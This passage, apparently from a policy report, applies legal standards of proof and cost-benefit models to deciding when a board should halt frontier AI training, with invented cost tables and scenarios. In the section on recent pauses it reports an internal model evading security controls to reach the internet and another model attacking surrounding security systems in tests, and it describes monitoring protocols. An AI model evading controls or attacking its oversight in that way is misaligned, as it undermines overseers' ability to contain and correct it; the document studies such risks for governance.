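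A high standard can be workable if the board keeps track of warnings that fall short of it and considers them together. Schauer and Zeckhauser calculate that if 2 percent of people are guilty and a guilty person is ten times as likely to face an accusation, one accusation raises the probability of guilt to 17 percent and three independent accusations raise it to 95 percent. Similarly, a board with a 75 percent standard that judged each report separately could reject three reports from different evaluators, although together they justified a halt. The calculation overstates the danger if the evaluators influenced each other or used the same faulty test.

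### When all major developers halt together

If developers halt together, much of the argument about rivals no longer applies. But delay does more harm as more developers join, because fewer companies remain to supply what the halted models would have provided. The table continues the example in which a crossing would do harm of 100.

| Who halts | Cost of delay | Cost of the lost lead | Harm averted | Break-even probability |
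|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10 | 30 | 50 | 80% |
| All major developers but one | 18 | 10 | 80 | 35% |
| All major developers | 20 | 0 | 100 | 20% |

The figures are invented, but they show which reasons for requiring strong proof weaken when a halt is joint rather than lone. The loss of a lead shrinks or disappears, and the halt averts more of the harm. More benefits are lost, so someone who objects mainly to delayed cures should object more to a joint halt. The chance of catching a missed crossing later stays about the same.

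A joint halt is harder to abuse in one respect, because a member that raises the alarm must stop its own training too, which makes the alarm more credible. This protects least against abuse by the leading company, which keeps its lead during a joint halt and can go on selling the best existing model. False joint halts would probably also do more damage to the board's authority, since each one would set back every member.

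All of this assumes that the members really stop. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause would need several major companies in several countries to stop at the same time, under rules everyone could verify. Geo.tv reports that the company compared this to nuclear arms control but expected it to be harder, because AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. One large hidden program would make a joint halt resemble the middle row of the table, and the other members might not know.

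Anthropic also said in June that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", five months before Amodei called stopping or pausing undesirable. The statements are compatible if he objects only to a full stop, or doubts that China would keep its side of an agreement. He wrote in his September essay that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. A verified joint halt would therefore address his worry about authoritarian states, but not his concern about lost benefits.

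## The case against a fixed probability threshold

People who want training to stop at a 1 percent probability of a crossing agree with people who want 75 percent that a charter can fix a number in advance. Some legal scholars doubt this. Kaplow, who endorses the break-even rule for decisions about future conduct, thinks many other standards should depend on how people respond to them. Defenders of relative plausibility theory think judges and juries compare explanations instead of calculating probabilities. Other critics object to deriving a standard of proof from costs and benefits at all.

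### How developers respond to a standard

A standard of proof affects people who never appear before a court, because the risk of punishment deters harmful acts and also discourages some harmless ones. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, gives the example of doctors who avoid high-risk patients for fear of malpractice suits.

To find the best standard, Kaplow considers what would happen if a court began to accept slightly weaker evidence. Some people would abandon harmful plans because punishment had become more likely, and others would abandon harmless plans for the same reason. The court should keep relaxing the standard until the next step would cost more than it gained. Kaplow writes the resulting rule as a test of the likelihood ratio. The court should impose liability when

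likelihood ratio > (C × L) / (D × G)

A small increase in the chance of punishment leads people to abandon C harmless acts and D harmful ones. L is the value lost with each harmless act abandoned, and G is the net harm avoided with each harmful one.

The break-even rule for halts can take the same form. Halting when the posterior exceeds 1/(1+R) means halting when

likelihood ratio > (prior probability of no crossing × F) / (prior probability of a crossing × M)

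Both rules compare losses, but the break-even rule weights them by how common harmless and dangerous runs are, while Kaplow's rule for punishment weights them by how readily people give up each kind. Kaplow's rule doesn't use the prior, so the evidence it requires doesn't correspond to any fixed posterior probability.

To apply this to AI, suppose a charter requires a halt for any model that scores above a cutoff on the test from the earlier worked example, and that the developer would lose 50 from a halt. Kaplow assumes that people know which kind of act they are planning, so suppose the developer does too. The table shows what the developer can expect to lose from a halt if it starts the run.

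| Cutoff score | Run that will not cross | Run that will cross |
|---|---|---|
| 1.69 | 2.3 | 31 |
| 0.59 | 13.8 | 46 |

A developer starts a run only if it expects to gain more than this. Lowering the cutoff from 1.69 to 0.59 therefore deters harmless runs worth between about 2 and 14 to their developers, and dangerous runs worth between 31 and 46. If most dangerous runs are frontier projects worth hundreds, the lower cutoff deters hardly any of them, but it still deters small harmless projects.

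Now suppose that, for the same increase in the chance of a halt, developers abandon four harmless runs for every dangerous one. The public loses 3 with each harmless run and avoids a net harm of 9 with each dangerous one, so Kaplow's rule requires a likelihood ratio above 12/9, or 1.33. Evidence of that strength gives a posterior of 25 percent when the prior is 20 percent, and 57 percent when the prior is 50 percent. A charter that fixed either posterior as its threshold would set the wrong standard for runs with the other prior.

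Developers often won't know in advance whether a run will cross. A developer that puts the chance at 20 percent can expect to lose about 20 under the lower cutoff and 8 under the higher one. It will drop any run worth less than its expected loss, so among runs given this estimate, the standard deters harmless and dangerous ones equally.

The developer may also be able to choose whether to run the test. Suppose the charter sets a 10 percent standard and the board currently puts the probability of a crossing at 8 percent. Training will continue if no test is run, but a test would create an 18.5 percent chance of a halt, so a developer that cares only about continuing will not test. If the board instead puts the probability at 20 percent, it will halt training unless it sees reassuring evidence. A test then gives the developer about a 60 percent chance of continuing, so it will want to run one.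 A fixed threshold therefore gives developers just below it a reason to avoid testing, and moving the threshold only changes which developers have that reason.

Much of the reply comes from Kaplow's own distinction between judging past acts and regulating future conduct. Once a training run is under way, the developer has already decided to start it, but a halt can still prevent harm, so the break-even rule suits the board's decision.

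A standing charter both prevents harm and influences what developers do beforehand, and Kaplow says such mixed cases require both analyses. The simplest way to combine them is to add the effects on behavior to the two losses. At R = 9, the break-even probability is 10 percent. If each false halt also deters another developer from a harmless run, and that causes an equal loss, F doubles and the break-even probability rises to 18 percent. If each correct halt also deters another dangerous run, M doubles too, and the break-even probability returns to 10 percent. Drafters would have to guess at these effects until a halting rule had been in force for some years.

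A charter can also influence developers without changing the threshold. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, treats enforcement effort and weaker evidence requirements as substitutes. Extra enforcement costs money but, under standard assumptions, discourages fewer harmless acts than a weaker evidence requirement that achieves the same deterrence. A charter could pay for inspectors to run the tests themselves, so that developers could not avoid testing.

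He also finds, more surprisingly, that a stricter standard can increase the number of mistaken punishments, because more people undertake harmless acts and so risk being punished by mistake. A similar increase seems unlikely for halts. In the example, raising the cutoff from 0.59 to 1.69 reduces a harmless run's chance of being halted from 27.6 to 4.5 percent, so developers would have to start more than six times as many harmless runs before false halts increased.

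For preliminary steps, such as opening an investigation, Kaplow thinks there is no fixed cutoff even for the likelihood ratio. In his example, a case with a ratio of 2.1 should continue because its cutoff is 1.8, while a stronger case with a ratio of 3.7 should stop because its cutoff is 5.6. The cutoffs can differ this way if the second investigation would be much more expensive. A board might likewise follow up a mildly suspicious score with a cheap test but decline to take apart a whole training pipeline over a somewhat worse score.

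### Comparing explanations instead of probabilities

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that jurors choose the best explanation of the evidence, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation, rather than adding up probabilities. Their account fits earlier psychological research by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who proposed that jurors reach verdicts by building stories. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, says that any lawyer will recognize this description, since lawyers learn to win trials by telling a compelling story.

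A panel that followed Allen and Pardo would decide whether a model had crossed or the test was flawed by comparing the two explanations, not by asking the evaluators for percentages. Each side would have to explain all the observations, so a developer who blamed the test would have to say what was wrong with it. If the model had memorized the questions, it should do much worse on new ones. If the graders were too generous, independent graders should give lower marks. Those who allege a crossing would have to explain any result that a capable model shouldn't produce, such as failure on an easier version of the same task. The panel would then accept whichever explanation fitted the observations better.

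Comparing explanations is a good way to examine a disputed test, because both sides must make claims that can be checked. But it identifies only the better explanation, and a board may need to act on the weaker one. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false halt, the board should halt when the probability of a crossing is 15 percent, even though a flawed test is a much better explanation. A panel could compare explanations to work out what probably happened, but it would still need a threshold to decide what to do.

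Cheng tries to reconcile the two approaches. He thinks the mistake is translating "preponderance of the evidence" as a probability above 50 percent. In his version, the plaintiff wins if the plaintiff's account is more probable than the defendant's, given the evidence. The two probabilities need not add up to 100 percent, since both accounts may be wrong.

This changes the result for the earlier charter with three conditions, each 60 percent likely. The chance that all three hold is only 22 percent, so under an ordinary preponderance standard a developer benefits from disputing as many conditions as possible. Under Cheng's rule, the panel compares the crossing with each alternative separately. The most probable alternatives, in which exactly one condition fails, have a probability of 14 percent each, so the panel finds a crossing even though there is a 78 percent chance that none has occurred.

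The result also depends on how broadly the developer may state its case. Suppose the panel assigns a probability of 40 percent to a crossing, 25 percent to memorized questions, 20 percent to generous grading, and 15 percent to a test easier than the real task. A crossing is more probable than any one of these flaws but less probable than the three combined, at 60 percent. Cheng would let a party combine possibilities within one legal element but not across elements. If the charter defines a crossing by a single capability, the developer can therefore argue that the model lacks it, and Cheng's rule becomes the 50 percent standard. If the charter splits the same capability into three conditions, the developer may lose on the same evidence.

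The ratio test also depends on costs. Cheng derives it by minimizing the expected cost of errors, and his threshold is one only because he assumes, as civil courts do, that the two errors are equally bad. Without that assumption, the panel should halt when the probability of a crossing, divided by the probability of the rival account, exceeds 1/R. If there are only two possible accounts, this is equivalent to the break-even rule.

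With more accounts, the panel can halt too readily. Suppose R is 9, a crossing is 4 percent likely and each of three flaws is 32 percent likely. The panel halts because the crossing is one-eighth as probable as any single flaw, which is more than one-ninth. If a false halt is a loss of 1 and a missed crossing is a loss of 9, the expected loss is 0.96 from halting and 0.36 from continuing. Cheng concedes that judging each account in isolation is "almost certainly suboptimal" if trials are meant to maximize social welfare. He defends it for courts that want to settle on a single true account.

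He also acknowledges that his model neglects base rates. To treat the parties equally, he has the court start from even odds, whatever is generally true of such cases. He illustrates the resulting error with a problem by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A witness who is right 80 percent of the time says that a cab was blue, in a city where only 15 percent of cabs are blue. The probability that it was blue is 41 percent, but a court that started from even odds would put it at 80 percent. A panel would make the same mistake if it treated an alarming score from a modest model the same way as an identical score from the largest model yet trained.

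Cheng uses this neglect to explain why courts resist purely statistical evidence. In a standard example, an unidentified blue bus forces a driver off the road, and one company owns 80 percent of the blue buses in town. Courts generally refuse to hold the company liable on that figure alone. Cheng argues that the company would own about 80 percent of the buses whichever company's bus was involved, so the figure hardly favors either account. By the same reasoning, the panel would learn almost nothing about the next model from the fact that four in five models of a certain size have crossed. A limit on computing power depends entirely on evidence of this kind. A board trying to prevent harm should use such evidence as its prior, even though a court may have good reasons to ignore it when assigning blame.

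### Objections to weighing costs and benefits

Laurence Tribe feared that formulas would lead jurors to see their task as "a largely mechanical and automatic role". In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) argues that this criticism is weaker for decisions about future danger, such as preventive sanctions, which restrain people because of what they may do. These sanctions already have a utilitarian aim, and predictions are probabilistic whether or not anyone puts a number on them. Both points also apply to halting AI training.

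Jellema doesn't reject decision theory, but he shows how hard it is to apply. He invents a sanction that lets a court send repeat violent offenders to a treatment facility for up to two years. He first assumes that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. After allowing for the downsides of correct detention, he gets a threshold of about 10 percent, which he considers far too low. He then revises his values until detaining a harmless person is 0.7 times as bad as failing to detain a dangerous one. This gives a threshold of about 52 percent, which he finds reasonable. He calls this moving back and forth between principles and judgments *reflective equilibrium*, a term from moral philosophy.

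A developer or regulator could abuse this method by adjusting the costs to get the threshold it wanted. Jellema, however, has an independent reason for his revision. The original ten-to-one ratio came from an example comparing three days of confinement with a murder, but the sanction he considers lasts up to two years, and many violent crimes are much less serious than murder. A board that finds a 1 percent threshold absurd should likewise have to identify which cost it got wrong.

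Some of the harms in Jellema's example have no close equivalent for a laboratory. The largest harms he lists for wrongful detention are the loss of liberty and the stigma, which can damage a person's career, relationships and health. He also cites the argument that even correct preventive detention sacrifices the detained person's welfare to the public good, although that person has not yet done anything to deserve it. A halt may cost investors and employees a great deal, and those losses belong in F, but it doesn't detain anyone. Detention also requires a court to predict a person's future choices, whereas a crossing is a fact about the model as it is now.

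The lack of agreement about costs does carry over to halting AI training. Jellema describes a study of physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals in which the typical former patient thought one needless use was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, which implies a threshold of 99.3 percent. The typical doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless uses, which implies a threshold of 12.5 percent. Developers and the people who live with the risks of their models may be just as far apart. Jellema concludes that surveys can't supply the costs because there is no social consensus, so someone has to propose figures and defend them openly.

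Jellema's doubts about a single fixed standard also apply to halting AI training. If ten needless short commitments are as bad as one murder, a short commitment is justified when the probability of murder exceeds 9 percent. If one needless two-year commitment is as bad as ten minor assaults, the probability of assault must exceed 91 percent. A vague standard such as "likely" would let judges adapt to each case, but each judge could also apply a private threshold. When researchers asked judges what probability they required for short-term commitment, the answers ranged from 1 to 56 percent. Jellema suggests either several narrower standards, which for AI could mean separate thresholds for short and long halts, or a list of factors for the court to weigh.

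A third difficulty is that experts can settle the value question before the judge sees it. The designers of one criminal risk-assessment tool calibrated it to err on the side of caution because they thought underestimating risk was the worse mistake. Experts often report only "low", "medium" or "high" risk, and courts almost always intervene when the label is "high". An AI evaluator who reports a "high" capability or says that a crossing "cannot be ruled out" has also applied a threshold, perhaps without saying so. Raising an estimate to be safe counts the danger twice, just as a pessimistic prior does. Evaluators should therefore report their honest probability and leave the caution to the board.

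Jellema considers a second standard, for the quality of the evidence behind a probability. Some American courts have required proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a person is "likely" to do serious harm. On one reading, this means being 90 percent confident that the true risk is above 50 percent. With one risk-assessment method, meeting that standard requires a predicted risk of at least 65 percent. A critic quoted by Jellema says such two-part standards may be a "sleight of hand", because they make a low threshold sound high.

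For a halt, the second requirement can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the evaluators think the true chance of a crossing is equally likely to be 2 percent or 22 percent, depending on which account of the test is right. The average is 12 percent, so at R = 9 the board should halt. If the charter also required 90 percent confidence that the chance was above 10 percent, training would continue. As Jellema notes, uncertainty about an estimate is as much a reason to revise it upward as downward. It may be a reason to look for more evidence, but not to assume in the meantime that the developer is right.

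### A defense without utilitarianism

Günther shows that someone can minimize expected costs without being a utilitarian. His judge aims to give people what they deserve and to avoid punishing anyone undeservedly. Every wrong verdict is an injustice, and a wrongful conviction is a greater injustice the harsher the punishment. If a wrongful conviction is *s* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the break-even formula gives a threshold of s/(s + 1). Günther illustrates this by counting every three years in prison as one unit of severity. A 30-year sentence then has an *s* of 10 and a threshold of 91 percent, the same as Blackstone's ratio gives.

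Decision theory ranks outcomes by whatever the decision-maker values, and Günther's judge values only justice. This answers the complaint that decision theory forces a court to trade justice for social benefits. Because an undeserved punishment is always worse than none, *s* is greater than one and the threshold is always above 50 percent. Günther counts this as an advantage over theories that could require a judge to convict someone who is probably innocent.

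That result doesn't apply to halting a training run, though a developer might cite it to argue that no halt should rest on a probability below one-half. Günther deliberately leaves deterrence and the prevention of future crimes out of his calculation, and those are most of the reasons for ordering a halt. The two aims he keeps have little bearing on a decision that punishes no one. His argument supports minimizing expected costs, but anyone who applies it to a training run has to choose different costs.

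### What defeats the calculation and what changes its inputs

The cost calculation fails for anyone who refuses to trade false halts against missed crossings. A government might hold that no board may stop a lawful project without proof of danger, however great the possible harm. Raising M, the cost of a missed crossing, would never lower that government's threshold, so no cost ratio can represent its view. This position is easier to defend when a person's liberty is at stake than when a training run is, since regulators already refuse licenses to power plants and drugs without proving that they would do harm.

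The break-even rule is also wrong for decisions that don't prevent harm directly. A fine for hiding test results works by changing what developers do, so its standard of proof should depend on how much concealment it deters and how much honest work it discourages. If a panel is only publishing a finding about what a past model could do, it could reasonably accept the best explanation of the evidence.

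Most of the other objections change the numbers in the inequality for halting. If a halting rule discourages harmless projects, F is larger, and if it deters dangerous ones, M is larger. Disagreement about costs produces a range of thresholds instead of one, and a possible flaw in the test lowers the probability of a crossing. The developer's incentive to avoid testing is harder to deal with because it exists just below any threshold the drafters choose, so they would need to make the tests compulsory.

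## How large the two losses are

To apply the break-even rule, a board needs the ratio between two losses that nobody has measured. It can at least split each loss into parts and estimate them separately. If a model has crossed, the harm that a halt averts is

(probability that the crossing leads to harm) × (size of the harm) × (share of the harm that a halt prevents)

The cost of the halt is

idle computers and staff + delayed benefits + lost position against rivals − safety gained in the meantime

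When a halt costs the same whether or not the model has crossed, the loss from a false halt (F) is that cost, and the loss from a missed crossing (M) is the harm the halt would have averted minus that cost. The break-even probability is, as before, the cost divided by the harm averted. Suppose a crossing would lead to a $300 billion cyberattack one time in ten, and a halt would prevent half of the damage. The harm averted is 0.1 × $300 billion × 0.5 = $15 billion, so a halt that costs $3 billion has a break-even probability of 20 percent.

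Multiplying three rough estimates gives an even rougher one. If the best guess is that a halt averts 100 times the loss it causes, the break-even probability is 1 percent. But if each of the three factors could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.04 to 27 percent. The ends of that range are unlikely, because all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction.

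### What recent pauses cost

Developers paused or postponed training several times in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing the company's research systems had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it gives no sum. The new monitoring remains an expense after the pause, and OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

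The pause was much narrower than the halt in the joint laboratory's charter. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI therefore kept its revenue and much of its research, which a broader order might have interrupted.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model got around security controls and gained access to the internet. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Shelving a finished model leaves no computers idle, but the developer loses sales and customers go without whatever the new model would have done better than the old one.

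A developer can keep its staff busy during a halt. When Anthropic postponed its next model's training by at least six weeks from November, small-scale research continued, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in the preceding months and was moving more than 100 others. Their salaries are not wasted during the delay, so the loss is the capability research they would otherwise have done, minus the value of their safety work.

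Lotz writes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down would hurt them competitively, but the article gives no figure for either, so an outsider can only estimate. If a laboratory's frontier training computers and staff cost $10 billion a year, leaving all of them idle for six months would waste $5 billion, and finding other work for half of them would reduce that to $2.5 billion. The losses from lost competitive position and delayed benefits could be much larger, but they are harder to estimate because they depend on what the next model could have done.

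The losses in these episodes were probably smaller than those a compulsory halt would cause. A company that pauses voluntarily can choose the moment, exempt its most valuable work and resume when it likes. The voluntary delay closest in length was Anthropic's, which Amodei described at the Council on Foreign Relations. The company held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months. This delayed only the release, and a company can keep training while it holds a model back.

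The safety gained during a pause is also hard to measure. OpenAI isolated its training systems from the internet more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Those improvements protect later models too, so they would have had some value even if the pause had been unnecessary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also reports better behavior. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But these are different models, and OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects for the improvement, so the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the pause.

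OpenAI already has a low standard of proof for halts that cause very little disruption. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue, which makes sense when a false alarm interrupts one job for an afternoon.

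### Keeping approved models in use

A halt costs much less if people can keep using existing models. Suppose current models produce $100 billion of benefits over six months and the next one would raise that to $115 billion. An order that shut down all advanced AI would sacrifice $115 billion, while one that stopped only training would sacrifice $15 billion.

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, describe a way to do this in an article published by Mint. Under their "hardwired pause", governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models but allow chips that can only run approved models. Some of these chips would have a particular model built into their circuits. Such chips already exist, but few buyers want them because a better model soon comes out. A long pause would remove this drawback and so make the chips more attractive.

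The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more. Governments would gradually retire the older chips, and researchers could still train models for declared purposes at internationally supervised sites. The professors acknowledge that governments would need a thorough census of existing chips and that the companies with approved models could become "privileged monopolists". High prices would cancel some of the saving, because people would use the approved models less.

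The board can impose a single six-month halt without new chips by ordering the laboratory to stop training and leave its existing models running. This keeps the loss small only if those models are safe to use. If the copy that alarmed the evaluators is already in use inside the laboratory, the board may also have to withdraw it.

### How much harm a crossing could do

Estimates of the harm from a missed crossing vary even more than estimates of what a halt would cost. The lower end is the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears a botnet could do.

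To compare deaths with money, economists look at what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a value of around $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. At that price, a pandemic that killed a million Americans would be a loss of $10 trillion. The deaths of all of the roughly 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, more than 10,000 times the loss from a $300 billion cyberattack, without counting anyone in other countries or in future generations. A price based on small risks may not apply to the death of everyone. In his calculations, Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population, but he notes that many people feel it is not.

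The probability that a crossing leads to such harm is even less certain. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* cites a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an existential disaster at 10 percent. That figure covers AI as a whole, not one model. If 100 equally dangerous models crossed before the danger passed, the chance would be about 0.1 percent per model.

Koessler and colleagues suggest working out in advance the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and using the result to set the capability threshold. If the drafters of a charter did this, the board would already have an estimate of the harm when an alarming test result arrived, and it would be harder for anyone to adjust the estimate to win an argument about a particular run. Koessler and colleagues warn, though, that limits on estimated risk give companies a reason to produce artificially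 low estimates.

### Three scenarios

The table gives the cost ratio for three kinds of crossing. In each case a six-month halt costs $20 billion: $3 billion for idle computers and staff, $15 billion for delayed benefits and $6 billion for lost position, minus $4 billion for safety gained. The probabilities and the cost of the halt are invented.

| | Cyberattack | Pandemic | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
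| Chance that a crossing leads to the harm | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Size of the harm | $300 billion | $10 trillion | $3,400 trillion |
| Share that a halt prevents | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Harm averted | $30 billion | $100 billion | $1,700 billion |
| M (harm averted minus $20 billion) | $10 billion | $80 billion | $1,680 billion |
| F | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| R | 0.5 | 4 | 84 |
| p* | 67% | 20% | 1.2% |

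In the cyberattack scenario, a false halt is twice as bad as a missed crossing, so the board should continue unless a crossing is at least 67 percent likely. A missed crossing is the smaller loss even though the attack would cost 15 times as much as the halt, because most crossings wouldn't lead to an attack and the halt would prevent only half of the damage. In the extinction scenario, the board should halt if a crossing is a little over 1 percent likely.

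If the laboratory could cut the cost of a halt to $8 billion by keeping enough of its other work going, the three break-even probabilities would fall to 27, 8 and 0.5 percent. If one crossing created all three dangers, the board should add up the harm averted, which comes to $1,830 billion and gives a break-even probability of 1.1 percent at the original cost. The extinction scenario accounts for nearly all of that total, even though it is by far the least likely.

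The table may understate the loss from a false halt, however. A model powerful enough to threaten extinction might also be powerful enough to transform the economy, and $15 billion would then be far too low an estimate of the delayed benefits.

### Economic models of growth and catastrophe

In Jones's first model of this trade-off, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. An American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years of consumption. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the limit is 10/1 = 10, so it is worth using AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. With a risk of 2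 percent, the limit is 5, which is already below six, so society should stop at once.

How long it takes to reach the limit of ten depends on how much people value extra consumption as they get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, society should use AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, with a one in three chance of extinction. Economists more often assume that the benefit of extra consumption falls faster, so that well-being has a ceiling. The risk-aversion coefficient measures how quickly the benefit falls. Society should stop after 4.5 years if the coefficient is 2, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent, and after 2.4 years if it is 3, with a risk of 2 percent.

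In Jones's second model, adopting AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent but carries a one-time risk of extinction. He asks how high that risk can be before society should never adopt AI, but his formula can also be used to value a delay, such as a halt. With a coefficient of 2, average future welfare per person, measured in years of present consumption, is 341.67 if society adopts AI now and 325 if it never does. If society adopts AI after six more months of 2 percent growth, welfare is 341.34. The delay therefore lowers each person's welfare by about a third of a year's consumption, or 0.10 percent, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.10 percentage points.

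The last column of the table gives the corresponding break-even probability, assuming a crossing leads to extinction one time in 50 and a six-month halt would prevent half that risk.

| Risk aversion and effect on deaths | Risk at which society should never adopt AI (Jones) | Cut in risk that justifies a six-month delay | Break-even probability of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 0.35 points | 35% |
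| 2 | 4.9% | 0.10 points | 10% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.06 points | 6% |
| 2, and AI halves the death rate | 29.0% | 0.32 points | 32% |
| 3, and AI halves the death rate | 26.5% | 0.29 points | 29% |

Delaying cures matters much more than delaying wealth. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent, the break-even probability with a coefficient of 2 rises from 10 to 32 percent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", while extra consumption is worth less and less to people who are already rich.

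Whether a halt is worth ordering also depends heavily on the chance that a crossing leads to extinction. In the earlier extinction scenario, that chance was 0.1 percent and a halt prevented half of it, a cut of only 0.05 percentage points. If that halt delayed 10 percent growth by six months, it wouldn't be worth ordering even if a crossing were certain. That assumption is extreme, though, because Jones says he chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and stopping one laboratory while existing models stay in use would probably delay much less than the whole economy's growth. His models also leave out safety research, and he accepts that waiting may be best while it can still reduce the risk. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work to pauses, and according to corrected code from August 2025, some pause is best in certain cases.

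*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows how faster growth can be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors won't be able to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. Suppose the new technology produces 10 percent more than the old one, a disaster would do damage worth twice the new technology's output, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and people discount the future at 5 percent a year. If the new technology improves by 3 percent a year, then by the paper's formula a sector should adopt it when the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster is below 0.11 percent. If it improves by 4 percent a year, the limit falls to 0.07 percent.

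A sector that waits gives up only the current gain of 10 percent, since it can still adopt the technology later. But an irreversible disaster would do more damage every year as the technology improved. So a developer can't show that a short halt is expensive just by saying that AI will bring rapid growth.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. They assume for simplicity that the chance of a disaster coming to light doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. That assumption is doubtful for a halted training run, because nobody learns much about the AI model unless evaluators keep testing it. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret its conclusions with caution.

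Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is much less favorable to long delays because he thinks superintelligence could end most deaths from disease and old age. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition deciding whether to have dangerous surgery. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

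That 97 percent is of little use in judging a six-month halt, which would delay those benefits without giving them up. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, so about 31 million people, or about 0.4 percent of the world's population, would die during the halt and miss the cures. If each of them counts the same as a survivor, the halt is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The figures behind the last column of the table then give a break-even probability of about 40 percent. Waiting looks worse in Bostrom's own timing models, which assume that one person in 40 dies each year. At that rate about 1.2 percent die in six months, roughly three times the share implied by his daily figure.

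Even so, Bostrom often finds a short pause best once a developer has a system ready to launch. He assumes in his model, without measured evidence, that researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system, making very rapid progress for a few weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year. If he is right, halting a run after it has produced a worrying model to study should improve safety more than an equally long halt earlier.

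He also lists ways a pause could backfire, including that a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban. In Jones's figures, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the loss from never adopting AI is 16.67 years of consumption per person, compared with 0.33 for a six-month delay. A 2 percent chance of becoming permanent would therefore double the expected loss from a six-month halt. A charter can reduce this loss by making a halt expire automatically unless the board renews it.

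Both writers show that some people lose more than others from the same halt. Jones finds that poor people should be more willing to gamble on AI than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom makes a similar point about the old and the sick, who may not survive a long delay. He considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Including them would make extinction a far greater loss. Governments in a joint laboratory could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about R.

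### Averaging over uncertain costs

A board that can't settle on one figure for a loss should use the average of the possible figures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the loss from a false halt is 1, and the loss from a missed crossing has a 90 percent chance of being 1 and a 10 percent chance of being 1,000. The expected loss from a missed crossing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9, so the break-even probability is 1/101.9, or about 1 percent.

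Averaging the thresholds for each case, instead of the losses, can give a threshold that is far too high, because a threshold can't fall below zero however large the loss becomes. The threshold is 50 percent if the loss from a missed crossing is 1, and 0.1 percent if the loss is 1,000. With a 90 percent chance of the smaller loss, the average threshold is 45 percent, and raising the larger loss to a million would hardly change it. Suppose the probability of a crossing is 10 percent. The average loss from a missed crossing is 100.9, so continuing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100.9 = 10.09, while halting has an expected loss of 0.9. A board with a 45 percent threshold would continue and accept an expected loss 11 times as large.

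Averaging the loss ratios can cause the opposite mistake. If the loss from a missed crossing is 10, and the loss from a false halt is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, the two possible ratios are 100 and 1. Their average of 50.5 gives a halting threshold of about 2 percent. But the expected loss from a false halt is 5.05, so R is about 2 and the correct threshold is 34 percent. The board should average each loss first and then divide.

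M should be the average over cases in which the model has crossed the threshold, and F the average over cases in which it hasn't. This matters when the same evidence bears on both the probability of a crossing and the harm. If a model easily designs a weapon in a test, it is more likely to have crossed the threshold, and it may also be well past it, where it could do more damage. The board should then raise its estimate of M as well as p.

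Averaging is more controversial when the disagreement is about values. One member might put the loss from a missed crossing at 1,000 because they count future generations fully, and another might put it at 1 because they count only living people. No later evidence about the model could show which of them is right. They could still negotiate a figure for M, and any figure between theirs would be better than averaging their thresholds.

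### Very small chances of enormous losses

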